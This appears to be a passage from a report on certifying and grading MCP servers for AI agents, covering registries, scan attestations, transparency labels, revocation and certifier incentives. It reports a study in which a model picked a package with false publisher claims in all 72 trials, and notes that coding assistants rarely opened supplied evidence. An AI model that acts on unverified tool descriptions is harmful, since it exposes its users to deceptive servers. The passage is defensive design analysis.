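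Agents may read such a statement and still misuse it. Louck and colleagues presented every package description as a statement by its own publisher. The model still chose the package with the false claims all 72 times, because it repeated who had made the claim and then relied on it anyway. It is more dependable to have the host enforce the limits, for instance by withholding private files from any server whose behaviour nobody has tested.

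A grade is easier to check when it is tied to an exact version. Anwen Labs publishes each grade with the specific commit it scored and instructions for repeating the scan locally. This helps against outdated results but may make gaming easier, because a publisher can repeat the scan and adjust a server until its grade improves.

Sohail suggests that registries list the hash of a server's tool definitions, a link to its scan attestation and the time of its last scan. Coding assistants rarely opened such evidence, so the host would probably have to check these fields itself. Shan reaches the same conclusion about signatures and build attestations.

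An "insufficient evidence" label is the most direct way to deal with unread source code. MCP Trust Registry's *mcp-trust* gives each scanned server a danger grade and a separate transparency level, and it shows no letter grade for unscanned servers. A low grade with low transparency means "cannot verify safe", not that the server is known to be dangerous. However, the transparency level depends on how many of a server's tools carry annotations, and a dishonest publisher can add those too.

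A grading service should withdraw a good grade when evidence is missing, but it should keep a bad one. MCP Observatory gave concerning grades to 101 servers without reading their source code. Schipper keeps those grades as a minimum estimate of the risk, because reading the code could only reveal more problems.

Published error rates need to cover high grades, because those are the ones that reassure people. SpiderRating manually checked its F-grade servers, raised the grades of 16 and confirmed the other 98, so about 14% of the F grades were wrong. That helps publishers who received an unfair F, but users worried about false assurance need to know how many A-grade servers deserve an F, which would require checking a sample of the A grades too.

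Revocation works only if someone finds the problem and people who have already installed the server learn of it. Removing a badge from a web page doesn't alert them. A host that checked the certification's status at every launch could refuse to start a server that had lost it. Certifiers also need an incentive to revoke certifications, as TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years suggest.

Charging the same fee whether or not a server passes removes the simplest incentive to be lenient, but a strict certifier might still lose publishers to a competitor. A registry or a group of buyers could pay for the reviews instead of publishers. Edelman proposes publishing users' complaints and making certifiers legally liable for careless certification, either of which would discourage leniency.

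Careful review is also hard to provide for everyone. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. That many certificates would cover about 3% of the servers in the official MCP registry.
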